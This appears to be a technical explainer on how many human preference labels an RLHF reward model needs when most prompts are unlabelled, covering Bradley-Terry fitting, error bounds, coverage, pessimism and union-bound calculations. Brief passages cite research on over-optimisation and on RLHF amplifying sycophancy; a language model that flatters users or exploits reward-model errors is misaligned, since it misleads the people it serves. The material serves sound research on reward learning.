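# How many preference labels a reward model needs when most prompts are unlabelled

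## The problem: few preference labels and many prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people like, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good response. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that RLHF relies on choices because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

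Preference labels are still expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 for about six weeks of deliveries, and he expects quality problems to spoil more of the early batches than of the later ones. But prompts accumulate whenever people use a chatbot, and a model can generate as many responses to them as developers need. Developers therefore often have a small seed set of n labelled comparisons and a very large prompt pool of N prompts without preference labels.

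### One prompt through the pipeline

Liu and colleagues borrow an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on language models. A person asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person chose GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one comparison, or preference label.

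The record does not include a reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, longer and more cautious, and a reward model trained on this pair alone could reproduce the choice by rewarding any one of those qualities. Telling which qualities explain the choice requires comparisons on other prompts.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. They fit this model to the comparisons and then use it to train the language model they want to improve, called the policy. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

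Nobody needs to label the prompts in that last step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the scores on those 31,000 depended on how well the reward model generalised.

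### What counts as one label

The size of a preference dataset can mean the number of prompts, responses per prompt, comparisons, or annotators per comparison, so the same budget looks very different depending on which number a paper reports.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used their labelling budget to collect many comparisons per prompt. They showed an annotator between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36, and 33,000 prompts would give between 200,000 and 1.2 million. The larger figures overstate how much information the dataset holds, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking holds at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers, not 36, and all of it concerns one prompt.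 The overlap also made the reward model overfit in a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate data points. That is, the model fit the quirks of the training data at the expense of new data. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a newer dataset from Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected two responses per prompt and had three to five people judge each pair independently. They kept the three judgements that agreed best, discarded the pair if even those were far apart, and otherwise averaged them. The 40,476 samples in the release therefore rest on at least 121,000 individual judgements, and samples whose average rounds to a tie are not used to train the reward model. The extra annotators make each label less noisy but don't widen the range of prompts.

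### From choices to scores

Nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it states that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, people choose either response half the time. If y₁ is ahead by 1, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, about 88%.

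Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the logistic loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the seed set. A reward model that puts the chosen response ahead by 1 pays a loss of 0.31; one that puts it behind by 1 pays 1.31. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe, a language model converts each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, or features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The same weights serve every prompt, which is how a choice between two answers about South Africa can affect the score of an answer about something else.

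The formula also implies that even careful annotators produce noisy labels. When two responses differ in reward by 1, a perfect reward model would still mispredict 27% of choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If annotators choose independently and every pair has the same reward difference, that difference is about 1.6, and each annotator picks the better response 84% of the time. Reward differences vary considerably between real pairs, but one misleading label in six is a reasonable first estimate of the noise.

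Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of their scores. Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 3 and 2. Adding 100 to both leaves the difference at 1 and the predicted probability that the first is preferred at 73%. The same holds for any constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it raises the expected reward on that prompt by the same amount for every policy. So a response that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, and no labels are needed to find each prompt's overall level. The labels only have to determine the score differences within each prompt, including prompts that have no labels of their own.

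Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the same cancellation. It drops the separate reward model and applies the logistic loss to the policy itself. The reward of a response is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

How many labels a reward model needs depends on what it has to get right. A statistician might want small errors in the reward differences, so that the predicted probabilities are close to the real ones. Most benchmarks measure accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of new pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. A developer mostly cares whether a policy trained on the scores does well on the true reward, which people's choices are supposed to reflect.

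These can differ greatly. Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses whose true rewards are the integers 1 to 10, and we test three reward models on all 45 pairs with noiseless labels.

| Reward model | Average error in reward differences | Pairs in the right order | True reward of the top-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier: all scores correct, except that the worst response gets 11 | 2.0 | 80% | 1 |
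| Squeezed: the worst response gets 1, the others get 9.2, 9.3 and so on up to 10.0, in the right order | 3.1 | 100% | 10 |
| Top only: the best response gets 10, the other nine get 9 down to 1 in reverse order | 6.2 | 20% | 10 |

The outlier model has the smallest error in reward differences and respectable accuracy, but a policy that maximises its score gives the worst response available. Maximising the top-only model's score gives the best response, even though that model does poorly on both measures.

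Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a general version of the outlier problem. A low enough expected test error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a policy far worse than the best one. This happens because the distribution of responses shifts during reinforcement learning. If a bad response hardly ever appears among the comparisons, scoring it too highly barely raises the test error, but reinforcement learning then makes that response common. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point does not remove the problem.

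How much an outlier matters depends on how probable it is at the start of training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, wrong scores on very improbable responses hardly change the result of training. This guarantee requires the starting probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it is much more useful for short runs than for long ones. They also prove that some errors help, because scoring a mediocre but probable response too low can stop the policy from settling on it. The top-only model makes roughly this error on the runners-up.

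The squeezed model ranks everything correctly, but a policy that mostly produces the nine better responses receives almost the same score for each and so has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. True reward can't be observed directly, so they used a gold reward model, a strong existing reward model that stands in for human judgement. They then made a copy that kept every ranking but pushed the scores closer together. Although the copy was perfectly accurate, training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with imperfect reward models, including one that ordered only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

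Across the reward models in that experiment, the spread of scores on the policy's responses correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy correlated at about −0.4. The negative sign is weak evidence, because the set of models was small and included the copy built to demonstrate the point. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where a policy trained on an imperfect reward model stopped improving sooner and could get worse (over-optimisation). If a system only generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

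This kind of disagreement can arise without anyone designing it. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of their data and another on the multilingual part. On RM-Bench, a test of held-out accuracy, the multilingual model scored 82.4% and the English model 79.9%. On JudgeBench, another such test, the English model scored 73.7% and the multilingual model 69.4%. They then used each reward model to train the same policy, which initially scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. The policy's score rose to 87.0 with the English reward model and 69.8 with the multilingual one. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because each run used prompts from its own reward model's training set and Arena Hard uses an automated judge as a proxy for true reward. The English reward model was also much more biased towards long answers, and the judge may have the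 same bias. Even so, anyone choosing between the two on RM-Bench alone would have picked the one that improved the policy less.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder accuracy test in which a reward model must usually find the one right response among four. Scores on it correlate well with performance when a system picks the best of several responses. But the top scorer is not a safe choice for reinforcement learning, where a reward model works much better if it is built from the same model family as the policy. At publication, the top scorer was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family trained on a mixture of human and AI labels. *R-Align* (2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge, also found that accuracy alone was a weak predictor of how the trained policy performed. A measure that also checked the reasoning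 was a considerably better predictor.

A claim that some number of labels is enough therefore means little unless we specify the kind of reliability we need. The number of labels that is enough for 80% accuracy may be far too small to rule out a single outlier that would ruin the policy.

### How many labels developers have had

OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of annotators' time. The dataset had 123,169 posts after filtering, or about one comparison for every two prompts. Two years later, InstructGPT had slightly more labelled prompts than unlabelled ones, and about 40 contractors provided its human data.

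HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions but contains only about 40,000 labelled pairs. Lambert (2026) counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for language models. Wang and colleagues took some of their prompts from a public archive of a million chatbot conversations. Companies with popular products presumably hold far more conversations, but they don't publish how many they have or how many human labels they used for their latest models.

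In public data, at least, the number of preference labels, n, has stayed in the tens of thousands while the number of prompts, N, has reached the millions. For a fixed level of reliability, does the required n have to grow with N? Can adding more prompts, which costs little, reduce the required n?

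## How many labels are needed when comparisons are drawn at random

We can judge more easily whether n has to grow with N once we know how large n must be without a pool. Suppose developers draw prompts and response pairs at random, pay people to label n of the pairs, and fit the reward model once. Statisticians understand this case well, as long as the features stay fixed during training.

### The linear model and its error bound

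In the simplest kind of reward model, the reward is θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of d features and θ holds their unknown weights. The feature difference between two responses is z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose y₁ with probability σ(θᵀz). Minimising the logistic loss is therefore ordinary logistic regression on z, and it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

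Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the n labelled pairs, and I is the identity matrix. B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The small positive number λ makes Σ + λI invertible even when the pairs don't vary in every direction. With λ near zero, the square of the left side is the mean squared error in reward differences over the labelled pairs, because (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀz is the error for one pair. So the theorem concerns the statistician's kind of reliability, which is accuracy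 on pairs like those that people labelled.

Leaving λ aside, n has to grow in proportion to d and does not depend on N. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% barely changes n when d is in the thousands, because log(1/δ) rises only from 3.0 to 6.9.

The reward range enters through γ. If no feature vector is longer than L, rewards lie between −LB and LB, two rewards differ by at most 2LB, and

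$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}$$

is the slope of the logistic function at that largest difference. (The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents, but the proof gives 2LB.) When one response is far better, people choose it almost every time, and their choices reveal little about how much better it is. If the largest difference is 2, γ is about 0.105; if it is 5, γ is about 0.0066, and the same guarantee takes roughly 250 times as many labels. That overstates the damage. In large samples the error grows with 1/γ rather than 1/γ², so the factor is at most about 16.

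### Sixteen labels per dimension

Because C is unspecified, the theorem shows how n scales but doesn't give a number of labels. We can get a number from a lower bound on the error.

Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about the unknown weights. For one comparison, as Liu and colleagues write it, the information is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p is the probability that people choose y₁. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the choice is a coin toss, and then it equals a quarter. So n comparisons carry at most (n/4)Σ. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, the covariance of any unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of the information, here (4/n)Σ⁻¹. Weighting that covariance by Σ gives the mean squared error in reward differences:

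$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big]\;\ge\;\frac{4}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)=\frac{4d}{n}$$

Suppose we can tolerate a typical error of 0.5. If the true difference is 1, an error of that size moves the predicted probability from 73% to 62% or 82%. The squared error is 0.25, and 4d/n = 0.25 gives n = 16d. Halving the error multiplies n by four. Liu and colleagues list the feature dimensions of several language models, which give these minimums:

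| Features | d | Labels for an error of 0.5 | Labels for an error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative effective dimension | 50 | 800 | 3,200 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 768 | 12,288 | 49,152 |
| LLaMA 7B or Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 12,288 | 196,608 | 786,432 |

The figure for a 7-billion-parameter model is close to the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's summarisation dataset. It is also optimistic, because it assumes that annotators are equally likely to choose either response. At a reward difference of 1.6, the value implied by the agreement among InstructGPT's annotators, p(1 − p) is about 0.14 and n rises to about 29d, or 117,000 labels.

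### Why the representation matters more than the loss

Read literally, the table implies that a larger language model makes a hungrier reward model. But d counts every feature, including those that barely vary between responses. In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, d is only an upper limit on

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}$$

where s_j is the mean squared feature difference along the j-th direction. Statisticians call this sum the effective dimension. A direction with s_j far above λ counts as nearly one, and a direction far below it as nearly zero. If 50 directions have s_j = 1, the other 4,046 have s_j = 0.00001, and λ is 0.01, the effective dimension is about 54. The price is the term λB² in the bound. That price stays low only if the qualities people care about lie along the 50 strong directions, since otherwise the weights have to be large to pick them up.

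A good pretrained representation reduces the number of dimensions before anyone labels anything. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 50 cuts the minimum number of labels by a factor of 82. Changing the loss function on the same features can't give a comparable reduction, because the Cramér-Rao limit applies to every unbiased estimate and maximum likelihood already reaches it in large samples. Zhu and colleagues suppose that the features of meaningful prompts and responses lie close to a low-dimensional surface, but they don't measure its dimension, so the figure of 50 is only illustrative.

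The choice of loss makes a small difference. When people rank several responses, developers can model the whole ranking at once or split it into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that modelling the whole ranking gives a smaller error in large samples. In their simulations with three features, the advantage was greater with nine responses per ranking than with four.

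### Coverage and pessimism

Like any bound on average error, the theorem leaves room for an outlier that ruins the policy. Whether that can happen depends on coverage, which is how well the labelled comparisons represent the prompts and responses on which the reward model will be used. In the linear case it has an exact form. Let v be the policy's average feature vector, minus some fixed reference vector. The error in the policy's estimated reward is at most the average error above multiplied by

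$$\sqrt{v^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}v}$$

A low value means good coverage. If v has length 1 and points in a direction in which one labelled pair in 10,000 differs by one unit and the rest don't differ, the multiplier approaches 100 as λ goes to zero.

Zhu and colleagues construct a small case in which this ruins the policy. One prompt has four responses, and two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1:

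| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | One with B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | None |

Only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first feature. The annotator has a 27% chance of picking B, the worse response. If that happens, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses A or B, both at least a point below D. Labelling A against B more times doesn't help. The average error on the labelled pairs still goes to zero as n grows, because only one of the n comparisons is misleading. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

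Their remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated reward and choosing the policy with the highest result. The penalty is the coverage multiplier times the right-hand side of the error bound. For A and B, the multiplier grows like √n while the error bound shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty does not shrink as labels are added. D has no labels of its own, but the comparisons of A with B are enough to estimate the weight of its one feature, so its penalty shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 10 to 500 labels, run 100 times at each size, the ordinary policy did not improve with n, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

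With pessimism, the loss depends on how well the labels cover the best policy, or any other policy we want to match. Bad responses don't need good coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that underestimating a bad option does no harm, so the loss depends only on how far we underestimate the best one. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data is thin even if the true reward there is high.

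Developers can't run this algorithm directly on a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough substitute. It is rough because it measures distance from that policy, while the theory uses distance from the labelled responses, and the two can differ if the labelled responses came from other models. Explicit pessimism may also be unnecessary when the data is good enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for a policy that uses the fitted model's estimates without a pessimistic adjustment, which takes less computation, but the guarantee still depends on a coverage coefficient.

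*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) shows that every algorithm needs some coverage. If the feature difference between two responses is not a combination of the labelled differences, every algorithm fails for some true reward, however large n becomes. This can happen even when every response appears in the data. If people compare A with B and C with D, and the two pairs share no features, the labels give no way to compare B with C.

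### No method can do much better

The pessimistic method is close to the best possible. Let Λ be an upper limit on the coverage multiplier for the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any method there is a problem within that limit on which the loss is at least of order Λ√(d/n), which matches their guarantee for the pessimistic method when the reward range is fixed. Keeping the worst-case loss below ε therefore takes on the order of dΛ²/ε² labels, so doubling Λ or halving ε quadruples the number needed.

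*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where all the labelled responses come from one fixed starting policy. It defines a coverage number that compares how much the features vary under the target policy and under the starting policy, in the direction where the starting policy does worst. Any method that learns only from pairs of responses from that starting policy needs a number of labels proportional to this coverage number and to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error in the weights.

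In the hardest cases, the coverage number grows like e^R, where R limits how far the target's weights can lie from the starting policy's, so R = 5 means about 150 times as many labels. The proof uses a single prompt and a starting policy chosen to be unhelpful, so the result describes the worst case rather than what to expect in practice. The bound also doesn't apply when developers collect new comparisons from the policy as it improves.

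### Faster learning when the best response is clear

In all the results so far, the error shrinks like 1/√n. Choosing the best response can be much easier than measuring rewards, because the estimated differences in reward only need to have the right sign.

If two responses differ in reward by 1 and the better one is chosen by majority vote, the chance of choosing the worse one is below 0.5% with 50 labels on that pair and below 0.003% with 100. These bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Doubling the labels from 50 to 100 reduces the error in the estimated reward difference by only about 30%. If the rewards differ by 0.1, about 4,250 labels are needed to reach 0.5% under the same inequality.

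Chen and Tan extend this to many prompts with shared features. For any two responses to a prompt, their algorithm writes the feature difference as a weighted combination of labelled differences, picks the weights that give the least noise, and combines the observed log-odds accordingly. If every prompt has a unique best response, the expected loss for large n is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{C' H}\right)$$

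where C′ depends only on the reward range. The hardness H is the largest value, over all prompts and all inferior responses, of the estimation noise divided by the squared difference in reward from the best response. They also prove a lower bound of the same exponential form.

Because H is a maximum, one prompt with two nearly equal responses can determine the rate for the whole collection. H would be very large for most chatbot data, because open-ended prompts usually have many nearly equal answers: slightly rewording a good answer gives another good one. But ranking two such answers wrongly loses almost nothing, so the slower 1/√n guarantee, which Chen and Tan's algorithm also satisfies, describes performance better over the useful range of n.

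Large differences in reward make responses easier to rank but make their rewards harder to measure. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two factors that govern how fast a reward model learns, the margin between responses and how well the comparisons connect them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the idea of a margin to accuracy on held-out pairs, where an estimation error matters only if it exceeds the margin and reverses the order.

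### If the reward is not linear in known features

Developers usually train the whole language model on the comparisons, which changes the features as well as the weights. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to curved reward functions, but the extended bound contains a term that depends on the curvature and does not shrink as n grows.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term and recovers an error that shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of trainable parameters. The result assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward, that the reward changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the labelled pairs provide information about every direction in parameter space. The last condition can't hold when there are fewer labels than parameters, because each comparison provides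 information about only one direction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a reward model that trains all 7 billion of its parameters on 65,000 labels. Such models still work, which suggests that few of those directions matter, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

Another approach replaces d with a measure of how many different reward functions the model could represent. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove bounds for a finite set of candidate functions, where the logarithm of the number of candidates takes the place of d. They study numerical ratings instead of choices, so their constants don't apply to choices. They also show that modelling errors depending only on the prompt cancel when the model learns from differences between ratings, but can leave a permanent error when it fits the ratings directly.

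Errors that vary between responses to the same prompt do not cancel. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies systems that must infer a hidden state and so have only approximate features. Its error bound has one part from sampling noise, which shrinks with more labels, one from the inexact features, and one from regularisation. Once the number of labels reaches the order of 1 divided by the feature error, the inexact features contribute about as much as the sampling noise, and further labels help less and less.

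*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) finds a similar floor for general function classes when the system learns as it acts. Its bound on total loss includes a term proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the modelling error, so the bound on loss per round never reaches zero. The analysis assumes well-behaved noise and a limit on the modelling error at every point, which is hard for a reward model to satisfy on unfamiliar responses.

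### If labels are not independent

The formula n = 16d counts independent comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs, and in that bound n is the number of rankings. For InstructGPT, n is therefore about 33,000, however many pairs the rankings produced. The extra pairs may help more than this implies, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error.

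Lee and colleagues separate the number of prompts from the total number of rated responses. For a finite set of candidate functions, one part of their error bound shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, and another shrinks as the total grows. With 10,000 ratings, using 1,000 prompts with ten responses each instead of 5,000 prompts with two each leaves the second part unchanged but makes the first five times as large. For a linear reward and enough prompts, the main noise term depends only on the total. So the case for spreading labels across prompts is strongest when the model has a lot to learn about how preferences vary between prompts.

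### If people do not share one preference

Annotators differ in care and in taste, with different consequences. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a sensitivity β, so that the probability of a choice is σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). Information scales with β², so an annotator with β = 0.5 provides at most a quarter of the maximum information from an annotator with β = 1, but more labels can make up for the difference.

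More labels can't make up for a disagreement about what is good. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer by 2 points of reward and 40% prefer a long one by the same amount. The short answer wins about 58% of comparisons, and a single reward model converges on a difference of 0.3 points, which matches neither group's preference. Liu and colleagues note that developers must first decide whether they want an average, a reward for each group or a reward for each person. The personal versions have more parameters to learn from the same labels.

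The Bradley-Terry model can also fail no matter how many labels are collected. Pukdee and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the fit converges on the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If no reward function reproduces those choices exactly, the learned reward depends on which pairs developers happened to compare.

The best-fitting reward model can even get an average preference backwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a prompt with four responses in two groups. People's choices between the groups favour the first on average, measured in log-odds, but the best-fitting model gives the second group the higher mean score. The example doesn't show how often real preferences behave this way.

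Optimising against the learned reward magnifies its remaining error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious quality. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward, so it favours both qualities. In one of the paper's examples, the reward looks predictive during training, but RLHF lowers the share of responses that people would accept. More comparisons drawn from the starting policy would make the estimate of that reward more precise but would not correct it.

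## Whether a larger prompt pool requires more labels

The minimum of 16d labels does not depend on N, the number of prompts. Whether developers can rely on this depends on how much the prompts have in common and whether the reward model has to be accurate on every prompt or only on average.

### Prompts with nothing in common, and prompts with one reward function

If a choice on one prompt gives no information about any other prompt, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the pool. With one pair of responses per prompt, there is one unknown reward difference per prompt. This is a linear model with a separate weight for each prompt, so the number of weights, d, equals the number of prompts, N. Reducing the typical error to 0.5 takes at least 16 labels per prompt, which is at least 16,000 labels for 1,000 prompts and 16 million for a million. A developer who labels only 10,000 of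 those million prompts learns nothing about the other 990,000, whatever algorithm they use.

At the other extreme, all the prompts share one reward function with d weights. Adding prompts of the same kind then barely changes the average error over the pool. If the n labelled pairs are a random sample of the pool, the mean squared error in reward differences is about 4d/n at best. With d = 50, reducing that error to 0.25 takes at least about 800 labels, however many prompts the pool contains.

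Real pools lie in between, because new prompts can bring new topics. Suppose 50 weights apply everywhere, and every thousand prompts add one topic with its own weight. Then d is 51 for a pool of 1,000 prompts and 1,050 for a pool of a million, and the minimum rises from 816 labels to 16,800. So n has to grow with N to the extent that new prompts add directions that matter for preferences. The theorems take d as given, so a developer can't use them to work out how quickly d grows with N.

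### Accuracy on every prompt

A reward model with a low average error can still be badly wrong on many prompts. A 1% failure rate means 10 such prompts in a pool of 1,000 and 10,000 in a pool of a million. A more demanding developer might want every estimated reward difference in the pool to be within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a single prompt whose response pair has feature difference z and was chosen without using the labels, the error in the estimated reward difference is roughly normal in large samples, with variance v/n. Here n is the number of labels, v = zᵀJ⁻¹z, and J is the average Fisher information per label. Under this approximation, the chance that the error exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−nε²/(2v)).

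The union bound states that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. If v is the same for every prompt, the chance of a failure somewhere in the pool is therefore at most 2N·exp(−nε²/2v). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{2v}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

At δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.6 for 1,000 prompts and 17.5 for a million. A pool a thousand times larger therefore needs only 1.65 times as many labels, as long as the new prompts are as well covered as the old ones.

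For a typical pair, v is 4d when annotators are equally likely to choose either response. With d = 50, one pair per prompt and ε = 0.5, the formulas give the following numbers of labels:

| Prompts and requirement | 1,000 prompts | 1,000,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, typical error of 0.5 | 800 | 800 |
| Shared reward, every error below 0.5 | 17,000 | 28,000 |
| Nothing shared, typical error of 0.5 | 16,000 | 16 million |
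| Nothing shared, every error below 0.5 | 339,000 | 560 million |

For the shared reward, requiring accuracy on every prompt increases the number of labels needed far more than enlarging the pool does. The accuracy requirement multiplies the labels by 21 for the small pool, and moving to the large pool then adds 65%.

The normal approximation is not a proof, but *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound of the same kind for logistic regression. For any one direction fixed in advance, the width of the bound depends on v/n and a logarithm, with no separate factor of d. The constants are larger than those above, and the logarithm also contains the number of distinct labelled pairs. The theorem applies only if no labelled pair remains too uncertain, which requires at least about 4d² labels, or 10,000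 when d = 50.

### The cap from the dimension

The logarithmic growth in required labels eventually stops because there are only d weights to learn. Once they are accurate enough, the reward differences are accurate for every equally well-covered pair at once. In large samples, this guarantee replaces 2ln(2N/δ) with the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For d = 50, that percentile is 67.5, so the requirement levels off at 54,000 labels.

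The union bound would reach that figure only at about 11 trillion prompts. With d = 10, the cap is already lower than the union bound at 1,000 prompts, but with d = 4,096, no realistic pool would be large enough for the union bound to reach the cap.

Adding responses has the same kind of effect as adding prompts. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, so a million prompts give 45 million pairs, and the logarithm rises from 17.5 to 21.3. But the union bound applies only to pairs fixed independently of the labels. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses that score well under a reward model fitted to those labels, so the responses depend on the labels and the model's errors on them are not representative. The guarantee that covers every direction at once still holds, so 54,000 labels is a safer figure than 28,000 for anyone who plans to train a policy.

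### One uncovered group

The calculation no longer holds if v rises as the pool grows. Suppose that in a pool of a million prompts, one in 10,000 asks about drug doses, and the rewards for this group depend on a feature that never varies between responses to other prompts. Estimating the feature's weight with a typical error of 0.5 or less takes at least 16 labels from the group. Random sampling needs 160,000 labels to collect 16 from the group on average, whereas a developer who knew about the group could label 16 pairs from it directly. If the group is a single prompt in a pool of N, random sampling needs about 16N labels, the same as when prompts share nothing.

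In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove this as a theorem. In their example, N prompts have two responses each, and the reward has two feature weights, α/2 and α√3/2. On N − 1 of the prompts, the better response's features minus the worse one's are (1, 0). On the remaining prompt, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). The better response's reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt.

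If T random labels miss the odd prompt and annotators always choose the better response, the best-fitting weights of length α are (α, 0). These weights rank the responses to every common prompt correctly, but on the odd prompt they score the better response α/2 below the other. Das and colleagues choose α so that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is at least 98% with 10,000 labels and a million prompts.

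The example is extreme. To make annotators almost infallible, the proof lets the reward difference grow with the pool, reaching 13.8 points for a million prompts. The error also affects only one prompt, so the average loss over the pool is about 0.000014 points. Whether that is acceptable depends on the prompt, because the error would matter much more if a bad answer could kill someone than if the prompt asked for a limerick.

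### Asking only when uncertain

Random sampling also wastes labels on pairs whose outcome the reward model can already predict. Several theorems cover algorithms that collect a label only when it is needed. Prompts arrive one at a time over T rounds, and in each round the algorithm chooses responses and determines whether a person should compare two of them. Here T replaces N.

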